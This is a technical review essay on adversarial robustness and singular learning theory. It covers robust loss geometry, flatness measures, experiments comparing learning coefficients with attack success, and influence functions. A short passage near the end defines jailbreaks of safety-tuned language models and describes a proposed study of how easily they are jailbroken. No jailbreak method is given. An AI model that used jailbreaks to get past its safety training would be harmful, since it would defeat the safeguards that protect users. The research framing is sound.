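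This account also suggests why adversarial training helps. Attacks push the training inputs in every direction, so the perturbed data vary along the dimensions that were missing, much as adding noise made the data vary along x₂. Haldar and colleagues add that covering more dimensions takes more examples, which could explain why robust training is so demanding.

A direction in which the data vary only slightly causes a different problem for gradient descent. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but settles those cases. A robust classifier has to use both features.

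The curvature of the loss along a weight is roughly proportional to the variance of its input. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so the weights on low-variance inputs change slowly. In the two-input regression with δ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 1, an error in w₂ takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size. A classifier can reach full accuracy before these weights have converged. In one simulation, training and test accuracy were both 100% after 100 passes through the data, but the decision boundary kept moving away from the data long afterwards.

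Haldar, Xing and colleagues prove the slow convergence for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In experiments on clean data, longer training and second-order optimisers, which correct for differences in curvature, made networks considerably more robust. The gains were smaller in networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. If more optimisation on the same data makes a classifier more robust, its vulnerability cannot be due to the data and architecture alone.

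### Shortcuts that fit the training data

Perpendicular attacks exploit inputs that differ slightly from the data. A network may also have learned a rule that works on the data but fails on quite different inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference for simple solutions can cause this. The argument is about AI alignment, where developers try to specify complicated values through training examples. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to those examples, a simpler rule may fit nearly all of them.

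Their argument rests on the same trade-off between fit and complexity as the earlier comparison of solutions A and B. If the intended solution's coefficient is higher by Δλ and its loss per example is lower by ΔL, the posterior prefers the shortcut, smaller terms aside, as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

Suppose the shortcut fails on one example in a thousand, and each failure raises the loss on that example by 5, so that ΔL = 0.005. If Δλ = 100, the shortcut holds most of the posterior until there are about 250,000 examples. If such examples never occur in the data, ΔL is zero and the posterior favours the shortcut however much data there is.

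Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because it concerns a Bayesian learner. As evidence that training can behave similarly, they cite work by Liam Carroll and others on transformers that solve regression problems. Those networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient. But in that case the simpler solution generalised, and the more complicated one memorised the training tasks. So a preference for low λ can favour either the better or the worse rule, depending on which is simpler for the network to represent.

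Training data also affect λ, so changing the data may change which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, a Bayesian learner would favour the one with the lower local coefficient.

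Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the coefficient of each rule. The most useful strings were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on suitably altered data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule. This supports the idea that λ influences what gradient descent learns, although Wang and Murfet note that the link between gradient descent and the posterior remains a hypothesis. The method also requires knowing both rules in advance, which is rarely possible for an unexpected shortcut in a large model.

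The bracket task also shows how a shortcut differs from a typical adversarial example. Swapping the brackets in "()" to get ")(" changes the correct answer, but a network that only counts brackets gives the same answer for both. That network responds too little to a change in its input, whereas a network fooled by a faint pixel pattern responds too much. Evidence that low λ favours shortcuts would therefore not show that low λ makes networks oversensitive to small perturbations.

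Watanabe's theorems assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so they cannot settle either matter. Levine therefore treats as open whether a small λ favours robust mechanisms, and points out that nothing in the theory rules out a shortcut.

Even in very simple cases, it is hard to predict what a network will do on new kinds of input. Levine discusses an agent that learns to collect a coin in a video game. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, "go right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. He asks how likely a network with one hidden layer is to follow each rule once the coin moves. For linear policies, the answer provably depends on how the game encodes its inputs and not on the initial weights. The problem is unsolved for networks of finite width, even with two hidden units.

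## Adversarial training and the shape of the robust loss

Adversarial training lowers the robust loss, which has its own landscape over the parameters:

R(w) = average over x and y of [ max over allowed r of ℓ(w, x + r, y) ]

The robust loss R is the average, over examples, of the maximum loss an attack can cause. For a fixed limit on the attack, R is a function of the parameters w alone. As with the clean loss, we can therefore measure the volume of parameters whose R is within t of its minimum and look for the exponent that describes how this volume shrinks as t decreases.

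A maximum of smooth functions has a kink wherever the maximising perturbation switches abruptly. Averaging over examples smooths these kinks out if different examples switch at different parameter values, but not if they all switch at the same one.

### A kink at the optimum

Take the earlier regression in which y = x₁ + noise, x₂ is irrelevant and both inputs are Gaussian with variance 1. Suppose the attacker may change only x₂, by at most s. Let e = y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ be the error on an unaltered example. The attack shifts the prediction by up to s|w₂|, and the attacker picks the sign that makes the error larger, so the robust loss on the example is

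½(|e| + s|w₂|)²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the same formula for attacks on all inputs with limited Euclidean length, with the length of the whole weight vector in place of |w₂|. Near the optimum, |e| averages 0.80. Leaving out smaller terms,

R(w) − R_min ≈ ½(w₁ − 1)² + 0.80·s·|w₂|

The allowed range of w₁ is proportional to √t and that of w₂ to t, so the area is proportional to t^(3/2), compared with t for the clean loss. The exponent cannot exceed 1 for a smooth loss with two parameters and a smooth positive prior. Averaging the loss over examples does not remove the kink because the best attack changes sign at w₂ = 0 for every example.

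The kink makes training robust in this example. Adversarial training sets w₂ to exactly zero unless the absolute value of the average of e·x₂ over the training set exceeds s times the average of |e|. With 10,000 examples and s = 0.5, these are typically 0.01 and 0.4. Adversarial training also sets w₂ to zero when x₂ hardly varies or is always zero, whereas ordinary training left it at about 1 in those cases. If x₂ is always zero, the clean loss has λ = 1/2, but the robust exponent is still 3/2.

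The Lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of the weights, also sets weights exactly to zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that adversarial training can be equivalent to the Lasso or to ridge regression, which shrinks all weights smoothly. It also shows that, with more parameters than data points and a small enough attack, adversarial training selects the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, even though all perfect fits have the same clean loss.

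The exponent also depends on how one measures the size of the attack. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) restates a theorem that, for any convex loss, an attack on a linear model shifts the output by at most s times a norm of the weights. The norm is |w₁| + |w₂| if s limits the change to each input separately, and √(w₁² + w₂²) if s limits the Euclidean length of the change.

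Suppose the attacker can now change both inputs, with s = 0.5. Both limits give the same best parameters, w₁ ≈ 0.52 and w₂ = 0, and therefore the same fitted function, with the same robust loss. But the exponent is 3/2 under the first limit, because |w₂| has a kink at zero, and 1 under the second, because the Euclidean length is smooth near this point.

Protecting x₁ raises the clean loss by about 0.12, but protecting x₂ alone doesn't raise it. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) finds both kinds of direction in linear classifiers with many inputs.

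### Why λ/n does not carry over

Watanabe's theorems require K to be analytic, and |w₂| is not analytic at zero. In this example we can easily get around that by treating the two sides of w₂ = 0 separately, since the robust loss is analytic on each. A more serious problem is that the robust loss is not the negative logarithm of a probability.

A probability density for y has to integrate to 1. If we turn the robust loss into a density in the usual way, as exp(−½(|e| + s|w₂|)²)/√(2π), the integral is about 1 − 0.80·s|w₂| for small w₂. Dividing by the integral normalises the density but changes the loss by about −0.80·s|w₂|, which cancels the kink. The exponent returns to 1, and the normalised loss no longer measures the damage an attacker can do.

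Without normalisation, the link between free energy and prediction error also fails. Suppose a learner weights each w by exp(−n times the robust training loss). The corresponding free energy grows by R_min + 3/(2n) with each new example, but the averaged prediction has an excess robust loss of only about 1/(2n), which comes entirely from w₁.

The difference comes from w₂, whose typical size under these weights is 1/(0.80·s·n). It is positive about as often as negative, so its effects on the averaged prediction nearly cancel. The free energy adds up the damage to each w separately, as if the attacker could use a different perturbation against each one, whereas an attacker who faces the averaged prediction has to choose a single perturbation.

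### Replacing the maximum by a distribution

One way to remove the kink is to make the attacker less precise. In Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, the attacker draws the perturbation r at random from the allowed range, with density proportional to

exp( κ · ℓ(w, x + r, y) )

and training minimises the average loss under this distribution. At κ = 0 the perturbation is uniform noise. As κ grows, the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations, and under suitable assumptions the average approaches the maximum. Ding and colleagues call this a Bayesian adversary because it starts from a uniform prior over perturbations and updates it towards those with a high loss.

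Ding and colleagues' training method, Abram, follows several perturbations at once. Each perturbation moves uphill on the loss with added random noise and stays within the allowed range, while the parameters move downhill on an estimate of the relaxed loss. They prove that the parameters converge to the minimum of the relaxed loss in the limit of infinitely many perturbations and under further assumptions.

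The relaxation restores analyticity for a smooth network, because the relaxed loss on one example is a ratio of two integrals over r, both analytic in w, and the denominator is never zero. In the regression with attacks on x₂, the kink becomes a parabola, (κ/3 + 1/6)·s²·w₂², and the exponent falls from 3/2 to 1.

The parabola replaces the kink only at tolerances below roughly 1/κ, so the kink is still visible at coarser scales. The change would make little difference to a learner with far fewer than κ examples. κ may also have to be very large. If the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation and the limit applies to each pixel value, the relaxed loss can fall short of the maximum by up to 1/κ per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so guaranteeing a total shortfall below 0.1 would require a κ of about 31,000.

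At κ = 0, the relaxed loss is the ordinary loss on randomly perturbed inputs, and Watanabe's theorems can apply to that noisy distribution. For any positive κ, the distribution of perturbations depends on w and y, so the relaxed loss is in general still not minus the logarithm of a normalised probability. This approach therefore recovers the volume formula for the robust loss but not the error formula λ/n.

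### A bound that allows for an attacker

PAC-Bayes bounds do not need a likelihood. They concern a network drawn at random from a distribution Q over parameters, and they limit its expected test loss by its expected training loss plus a penalty for how far Q is from a prior P. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, apply such a bound to the robust loss. With high probability,

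average of R over Q ≤ average of R̂ over Q + KL(Q‖P)/b + C

where R̂ is the robust training loss, KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, b a positive number chosen in advance and C a term that does not depend on Q.

The best Q weights each w by P(w)·exp(−b·R̂(w)), which makes the first two terms on the right equal to a free energy divided by b. The volume exponent of the robust loss therefore enters the guarantee, through a term of about (exponent × log b)/b. But the guarantee is weak. If the loss lies between 0 and B, C contains a term bB²/(8n), so b has to be much smaller than n to keep that term small. With b = √n, an exponent of 3/2 and 10,000 examples, the exponent's term is about 0.07, compared with 0.00015 for 3/(2n).

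Wang and colleagues do not use the exponent. They let P and Q be Gaussian and approximate the robust loss near the trained parameters by its second derivatives. With σ² as the prior variance, the bound, apart from C and smaller terms, becomes

R̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2bσ²) + (σ²/2) · trace of the Hessian of R̂

This trace, a standard measure of sharpness, takes a lot of computation for a whole network, so they penalise only the last layer's trace. For one attacked image, that trace is ‖h‖²·(1 − Σp²), where h is the input to the last layer and p is the vector of class probabilities.

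They compared this penalty with adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020. That method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the robust loss, then trains the network to do well at those shifted weights. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for one large vision transformer, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

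| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.8% | 44.1% |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 62.4% | 44.0% |
| With the trace penalty | 61.7% | 48.8% |

On CIFAR-10, weight perturbation gains 1.6 points and the trace penalty gains 0.9, which is below the one-point minimum that Wang and colleagues count as significant. On ImageNet, the trace penalty gains 4.7 points and weight perturbation gains nothing, although both aim at flatter solutions. The trace penalty also favours small features and confident predictions, so its gains do not show that flatness was the cause.

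### Robust overfitting

Networks under adversarial training often get worse at resisting attacks on new images while they are still improving on the training set. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Rice's learning-rate schedule. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 53.04% and ended at 46.35%. Over the same period its accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 81.91% to 84.81%, so the decline could not have been detected from clean accuracy alone.

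In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) asked whether the shape of the robust loss changes at the same time. They added random noise to each layer's weights, up to half the length of that layer's weight vector, then attacked the images again and recorded how much the robust loss rose. Because the noise scales with the weights, rescaling the layers doesn't affect this measure. The robust loss became much sharper as overfitting set in. Across all their networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. When they used the worst small weight change instead of a random one, the correlation was 0.54.

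| CIFAR-10 training method | Error under attack | The same with early stopping | Rise in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 |
| Label smoothing (less confident targets) | 61.2% | 54.0% | 0.65 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 |

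Adversarial weight perturbation reduces the error by 8.5 points at the end of training but by one point if both methods stop early. Most of its benefit in this comparison therefore comes from preventing the error from rising late in training. Entropy-SGD gives the flattest solution in the table but not the most robust one.

The correlation of 0.85 may partly reflect the network's confidence. Late in training, the robust test loss reached about 4, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.3, so the network was confidently wrong on many attacked images. Larger outputs raise the loss on such images and probably make the loss more sensitive to noise in the weights.

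Xu and Zhang propose an index that combines weight size and curvature. For each layer, they multiply the squared length of the weights by the trace of the Hessian and take the square root, then sum the results across layers. Doubling a layer's weights without changing the function divides the trace by four, so the index stays the same. On three image datasets, the index tracked the gap between training and test robustness as training progressed, though two quantities that both rise late in training will correlate anyway.

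They then used the index to adjust the learning rate, which raised final robust accuracy from 46.35% to 52.98%. This is about the same as early stopping, which gives 53.04% at the original run's best point.

### A comparison of 1,344 networks

The largest comparison of such measures is less favourable to sharpness. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices such as architecture, training method, batch size and early stopping, and released the networks and code as a library called MAIR. For each network they calculated the robust generalisation gap, which is training-set accuracy minus test-set accuracy, both under a ten-step PGD attack. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between this gap and several measures, all calculated on the training set.

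| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, on unaltered images | −0.07 |
| Sharpness, on attacked images | −0.22 |
| The random-noise measure of Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 |
| Size of the input gradient, on unaltered images | −0.42 |
| A PAC-Bayes flatness measure, on attacked images | 0.59 |
| Training loss on attacked images | −0.78 |

The first three numbers would be positive if sharp solutions generalised badly. Among networks that fitted the attacked training images well and were trained without early stopping, sharper ones even had clearly smaller generalisation gaps. The PAC-Bayes measure did well mainly because it separates robust networks from non-robust ones.

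But a small gap does not mean that a network is robust. A network that fails on every attacked image has no gap, and the sample included networks without adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found that the measure of Stutz and colleagues predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap, which partly reconciles the two studies.

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, so it measures how the network responds to a small attack. It was a better guide to the gap than sharpness, but the correlation was moderate and, surprisingly, larger gradients went with smaller gaps. The correlation averaged −0.45 when Kim and colleagues compared only networks with the same training method. When they compared networks with similar training losses on attacked images, it was −0.35, the strongest of any measure. One possible reason is that an overfitted network's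 loss has become flat around its training images but not around new ones.

The result suggests that sensitivity to inputs contains information about the gap that sensitivity to weights lacks, but it does not mean that large input gradients make a network robust. The input gradient was also consistently related to the gap in more than 100 RobustBench networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

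### What flatness can guarantee

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away. It uses relative flatness, the curvature of the last layer multiplied by the size of its weights, to derive a distance from each input within which the loss should rise by no more than a chosen amount.

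Even this local claim needs an extra condition. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the derivation assumes a minimum of the average loss is also a minimum for every example. At a minimum of the average, the gradients of individual examples only have to sum to zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with input x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.00232. The curvature formula gives an upper bound of 0.000011 on this rise, which is too low by a factor of more than 210.

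The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 test images, changing the input to the last layer by 0.1% of its length. In every case the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed, and the gradient term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. A corrected bound includes the gradient term, but it covers only changes to the last layer's input. Extending it to pixel changes requires a limit on how much the earlier layers amplify them.

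Another defect of the flatness formula is that adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class can make its value arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Opazo fixes this by first subtracting the average of the class weights.

### From sharpness to the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ does not have this last defect, since it stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates and ignores directions that never affect the function. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one network, its largest Hessian eigenvalue changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, but its robustness stayed the same, as λ would.

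But λ shares the problem that Opazo identified, because it too describes an average over examples. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warned that such an average can hide large changes in the loss at single points. The robust loss helps because it takes the maximum loss for each example before averaging. Most of the positive evidence about flatness concerns this loss, and Stutz and colleagues write that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness. Their results therefore give little support to a λ estimated from the clean loss.

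The exponent of the robust loss also would not show how robust a network is. In the regression with attacks on x₂, the exponent is 3/2 whether s is 0.001 or 0.5. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises, which λ does not capture. If that speed is what connects sharpness to robustness, λ omits the relevant information.

Practical estimates of λ are less distinct from sharpness than λ itself is. With strong localisation, the standard estimator returns a multiple of the Hessian trace. On the robust loss, it would therefore give nearly the quantity in the bound of Wang and colleagues, and could correlate with robustness simply because the trace does. With weak localisation, a direction with a kink like |w₂| would contribute 1 to the estimate instead of 1/2, so a higher estimate could reflect the kinks that the attacker creates rather than a more complex solution.

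## Experiments that compare the learning coefficient with robustness

Hardly anyone has measured the learning coefficient and robustness in the same networks. The only direct comparison appears to be Thomas Walker's *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory* (2024), which he published on his own website without peer review. Walker took up the question after discussions with Hoogland and also had helpful conversations with Murfet.

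Walker expected simpler models to be more robust. A classifier that works from individual pixel values probably needs a complicated rule, and many small details of the image can change its answer. A classifier that has learned higher-level features, such as edges, can use a simpler rule, and an attacker has to alter those features to fool it. If λ measures this kind of complexity, adversarial training should lower λ. The theory does not require this, and in the two-input regression, training with noise on x₂ made the fit more robust but raised λ.

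### Small networks on nine-pixel images

Estimating λ again and again during training is expensive, so Walker kept the problem tiny. He generated synthetic images of three by three pixels, in three classes of equal size, and trained fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. The smallest has about 100 parameters and the largest about 35,000. He trained them in three ways:

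- standard training on unaltered images, for 100 passes through the data
- adversarial training, also for 100 passes, in which PGD perturbed half of each batch by up to 2 per pixel
- adversarial fine-tuning, which took a network after standard training and continued for 50 passes on batches made up entirely of attacked images

To measure robustness, he attacked each held-out image with PGD and recorded the smallest per-pixel change that altered the network's prediction. The attack success rate at a given limit is the share of images for which this change is below the limit. He estimated λ with the SGLD estimator in DevInterp, a software package from Timaeus, and divided the result by the number of parameters.

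The estimate per parameter was highest after standard training, lower after adversarial training and lowest after fine-tuning. Attack success rates followed the same order at perturbation limits of 2 and 3, although the limit of 3 is larger than any perturbation used in training. The differences were about the same for all widths and depths. When Walker compared networks trained in the same way, those with higher estimates were usually easier to attack, and most of these correlations were statistically significant. The correlations were clearer for standard and fine-tuned networks than for adversarially trained ones.

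Walker also followed λ and robustness during training, with less consistent results.

| What Walker varied | Robustness | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or adversarial training, first few passes | Adversarial training reached it sooner | Spiked under standard training, then settled at the same value in both |
| Larger batches | Lower | Higher |
| Training for up to 192 passes, synthetic images | Fell | Changed little |
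| Longer standard training, MNIST | Fell | Rose |

The results for larger batches and for MNIST fit the hypothesis, but the 192-pass runs do not. In those runs, the network became easier for an attacker to fool while λ hardly changed, and this effect was stronger in a smaller network. The early results also complicate the comparison of finished networks. Fine-tuning left the estimate of λ unchanged in the early runs but lowered it in the later ones.

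### Why the estimates might differ

Walker does not say whether he ran the estimator on unaltered or attacked images, which affects how to read his main result. If he used unaltered images, only the standard networks would be near a minimum of the estimator's loss. Adversarial training on mixed batches settles on a compromise between unaltered and attacked images, and fine-tuning on attacked images alone probably moves the network further from the minimum for unaltered images. The estimator underestimates the learning coefficient away from a minimum, so this error alone could produce the order that Walker found.

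The error can be large. In the regression where the attacker could change both inputs, adversarial training moved w₁ from 1 to 0.52. At that point, with nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, the estimator applied to the clean loss gives a contribution of about −125 for w₁ instead of the correct 0.5. A smaller displacement would lower the estimate without making it negative. If Walker used attacked images instead, his estimates describe the robust loss, whose volume exponent can differ from λ.

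The training schedules also differed. Adversarial training and fine-tuning both used the equivalent of 50 passes of attacked images, but the fine-tuned networks trained for 150 passes in total and the others for 100. Walker argues that this should not matter because the estimate levels off during training. The estimate levelled off on the synthetic images but not on MNIST.

He also didn't control for the clean loss or the size of the weights. A network that fits the clean images less closely tends to get a lower estimate, because its loss has less room to rise when the sampler disturbs its weights. In Ji and colleagues' work on Pythia-1B, the estimate for the whole model mostly reflected the loss before sampling. The size of the weights matters because the sampler adds noise on a fixed scale, which disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones.

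Dividing by the number of parameters could also create a correlation. In a sufficiently wide linear network, extra hidden units leave λ unchanged, so λ per parameter falls as the network gets wider. If something similar happens in Walker's networks and the wider ones are also harder to attack, λ per parameter and attack success will fall together even if neither affects the other.

When Walker estimated λ separately for each layer, the three kinds of training stayed in the same order, but only the estimates for the input and output layers correlated with attack success. He suggests that the input layer matters because it receives the perturbation directly, and the output layer because it makes the decision. The earlier inequality between the gradients in x and in the first-layer weights offers another explanation for the input layer's correlation. That inequality concerns how steep the output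 is, so the correlation may come from the part of the estimate that measures sharpness.

### Estimates around single images

Walker also estimated λ around individual test images. For each image, he sampled random points very close to it, gave them all the same label and ran the estimator on this small dataset. George Wang and colleagues had introduced a related measure, the data-refined learning coefficient, in 2024. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes it as a measure of degeneracy over a subset of the data distribution. In Walker's version, that subset contains only points close to a single image.

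Among 32 test images, those with a higher estimate tended to need a smaller perturbation to change the network's answer. Walker suggests using the estimate to find images that are especially easy to attack. He doubts it would help detect attacks, since an attacked image can lie very close to the original.

The network's confidence might explain this pattern without λ. Suppose a network with two classes gives the right class a lead of 2 on one image and 6 on another. The same small random change in the lead raises the average loss about 43 times as much on the first image. An attacker also has a smaller lead to overcome on that image. Both measurements would then pick out the same images, and so would the loss on the unaltered image, which takes almost no computation. Walker did not check whether his estimate predicts anything that this loss does not.

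He left negative estimates out of his diagrams. Training minimises the average loss over the whole training set, so the loss around a single image generally still has a slope, and a steep slope makes the estimate negative. The slope tends to be steepest for images that the network classifies with little confidence, which are often the easiest to attack. Discarding negative values may therefore have removed many of the images that matter most. The relationship failed mainly for images that were not robust, which are the images this omission should affect most.

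A more convincing study would compare networks with the same architecture and training length, and estimate λ at a minimum of a stated loss. It would then test whether λ still predicts robustness after controlling for clean loss, weight size and the Hessian trace. The 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks that Kim and colleagues released would be a good place to start, because their robustness has already been measured.

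### Safety-tuned language models

The closest counterpart of an adversarial example for a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Sergio Estan Ruiz, a doctoral student at Imperial College London who also worked on the grokking study by Cullen and colleagues, proposed *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* as a project for a 2026 summer school. It suggests fine-tuning language models with several safety methods, tracking the local learning coefficient during fine-tuning, and testing whether its changes are related to how easily people can jailbreak the model. The description gives no results, and it is unclear whether the group obtained any.

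Researchers would have to choose a loss for such a study. Safety training moves a model away from the minimum of its original loss on ordinary text, so estimates on that text would have the same problem as estimates of Walker's adversarially trained networks on clean images. Estimates on examples of refusals would apply to a different loss, for a narrower task. The sampler would also have to stay near the trained model, which it failed to do with Pythia-1B.

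Even a reliable λ would be only one number for the whole model, while a jailbreak depends on a particular prompt. Estan Ruiz also proposes using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. He asks whether refusals are linked to particular patterns of susceptibilities, and whether safety training rearranges those patterns.

### Recording the loss on each example

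Susceptibilities and related measures use the same SGLD samples as the estimator of λ. The estimator averages the loss over all the data at each sampled w. If we instead record the loss on each example separately, we can see which losses rise and fall together as the parameters vary.

Bayesian influence functions use this information to ask what would happen if one training example counted for more. Give example i a weight cᵢ, normally 1, so that the posterior is proportional to the prior times

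exp( −c₁ℓ₁(w) − c₂ℓ₂(w) − … − cₙℓₙ(w) )

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Let φ(w) be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example. Differentiating its posterior average with respect to cᵢ gives

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov( ℓᵢ(w), φ(w) )

Raising cᵢ makes parameters with a high loss on example i less probable, so the average of φ falls if φ is usually high at those parameters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this usable for a single trained network by adding the Gaussian term that keeps samples near w*, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

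The classical influence function for the same effect is −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. In a singular model H may not be invertible, so practitioners have to modify it, usually by adding a constant to its diagonal. For regular models, the Bayesian version agrees with the classical one to leading order.

Kreer and colleagues predicted how a network's losses would change if they retrained it on altered data. Their method matched the best classical approximations and often beat strong alternatives. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, it also linked words with related meanings, such as "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". The method still has the sampler's weaknesses. Kreer and colleagues write that there is no rigorous way to choose β and γ, although these settings are part of the definition of what they measure.

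The loss kernel extends the same covariance to any two inputs, whether or not they were in the training set:

K(z, z′) = Cov( ℓ(z, w), ℓ(z′, w) )

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) treat a high covariance between two inputs as evidence that the network processes them similarly. They tested this on a transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97 perfectly, with separate symbols for the two tasks. If the tasks used separate weights, changing the weights for one should not affect the loss on the other. Among 10,000 inputs, the kernel separated addition from division, and covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero. This matches the predicted pattern, but it doesn't check the kernel against a known mechanism, because nobody had established that the network used separate weights.

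On ImageNet photographs, Adam and colleagues found a broad division between animals and objects, with finer groups such as dogs, birds and insects inside it. These groups appeared gradually during training, the broadest first.

The kernel also breaks down a quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation ν, into contributions from individual training examples. When z and z′ are the same input, K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on that input. Summing these variances over the training set estimates ν up to a constant factor, and ν determines the expected gap between test and training loss.

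### What λ misses about an attacked input

The two-input regression shows why this helps with adversarial examples. Its second input is irrelevant and has standard deviation δ in the data, and the attacker moves it by 0.5. Take 10,000 examples, the ordinary posterior and a wide prior, and suppose that the correct output differs from the fitted prediction by 1 at both the unaltered input (1, 0) and the attacked input (1, 0.5). The loss kernel then gives:

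| δ | λ | Loss variance at (1, 0) | Loss variance at (1, 0.5) | Correlation between the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00013 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

As δ shrinks, λ and the variance at the unaltered input stay the same, but the variance at the attacked input rises by a factor of more than 2,000 because the data no longer determine w₂ well. λ cannot measure this effect because the population loss gives such inputs almost no weight. The kernel also uses the training loss to sample parameters, but it can evaluate them on any input.

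The kernel can identify inputs where the data give little support to the network's prediction, but a high variance at an input does not show that the prediction is wrong. For example, if x₂ is always zero in the data, a fit with w₂ = 1 is easy to attack and a fit with w₂ = 0 is safe. Sampling around either fit makes the prediction at (1, 0.5) vary by the same amount, because the training loss does not depend on w₂.

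### How parts of a network respond

Susceptibilities link a change in the data to one component of a network, such as an attention head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a small share h of new data, with distribution q′, into the original distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

They then allow only the weights of component C to vary and define φ_C(w) as the resulting rise in the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ:

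χ = (1/nβ) · d/dh (average of φ_C), at h = 0

This derivative equals −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on the new data and L the loss on the original data. One can therefore use the same samples to estimate the effect of many data changes without retraining. The average of φ_C is closely related to the learning coefficient of that component, and Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of "rate of change" of the local learning coefficient.

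Replacing L′ with the loss on one token in its context gives a susceptibility for that token. Once each component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the component that damage the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the component probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component works against that prediction.

Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 attention heads of a small transformer with 3 million parameters, and looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern separated the heads that find and continue repeated sequences from the others. Earlier work on this model had identified the same heads as responsible for that behaviour, and the pattern appeared in all four training runs. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, while a pattern related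 to word boundaries accounted for over 95% in both.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed recognisable groups, including the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

For Wang and Murfet, λ describes the complexity of a solution, while susceptibilities connect the data to a network's structure. Studying adversarial examples usually requires that connection to the data. If q′ consisted of attacked images, for instance, each layer's susceptibility would measure how its learning coefficient begins to change as those images are added to the data. Adding them resembles the first small step of adversarial training, except that the attacks stay fixed while the parameters vary. Baker and colleagues studied only text, so it is unknown whether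 these susceptibilities would predict which layers adversarial training changes.

### A first test on adversarial images

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ran a preliminary test of Bayesian influence functions on adversarial inputs. Their paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, develops a way to detect inputs that a network handles abnormally. The method needs a set of trusted examples on which the network behaves normally. For each new image, it takes the label the network predicts, since the true label is unknown, and records the loss on that label while SGLD varies the weights. It treats an image as suspicious if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses on trusted images.

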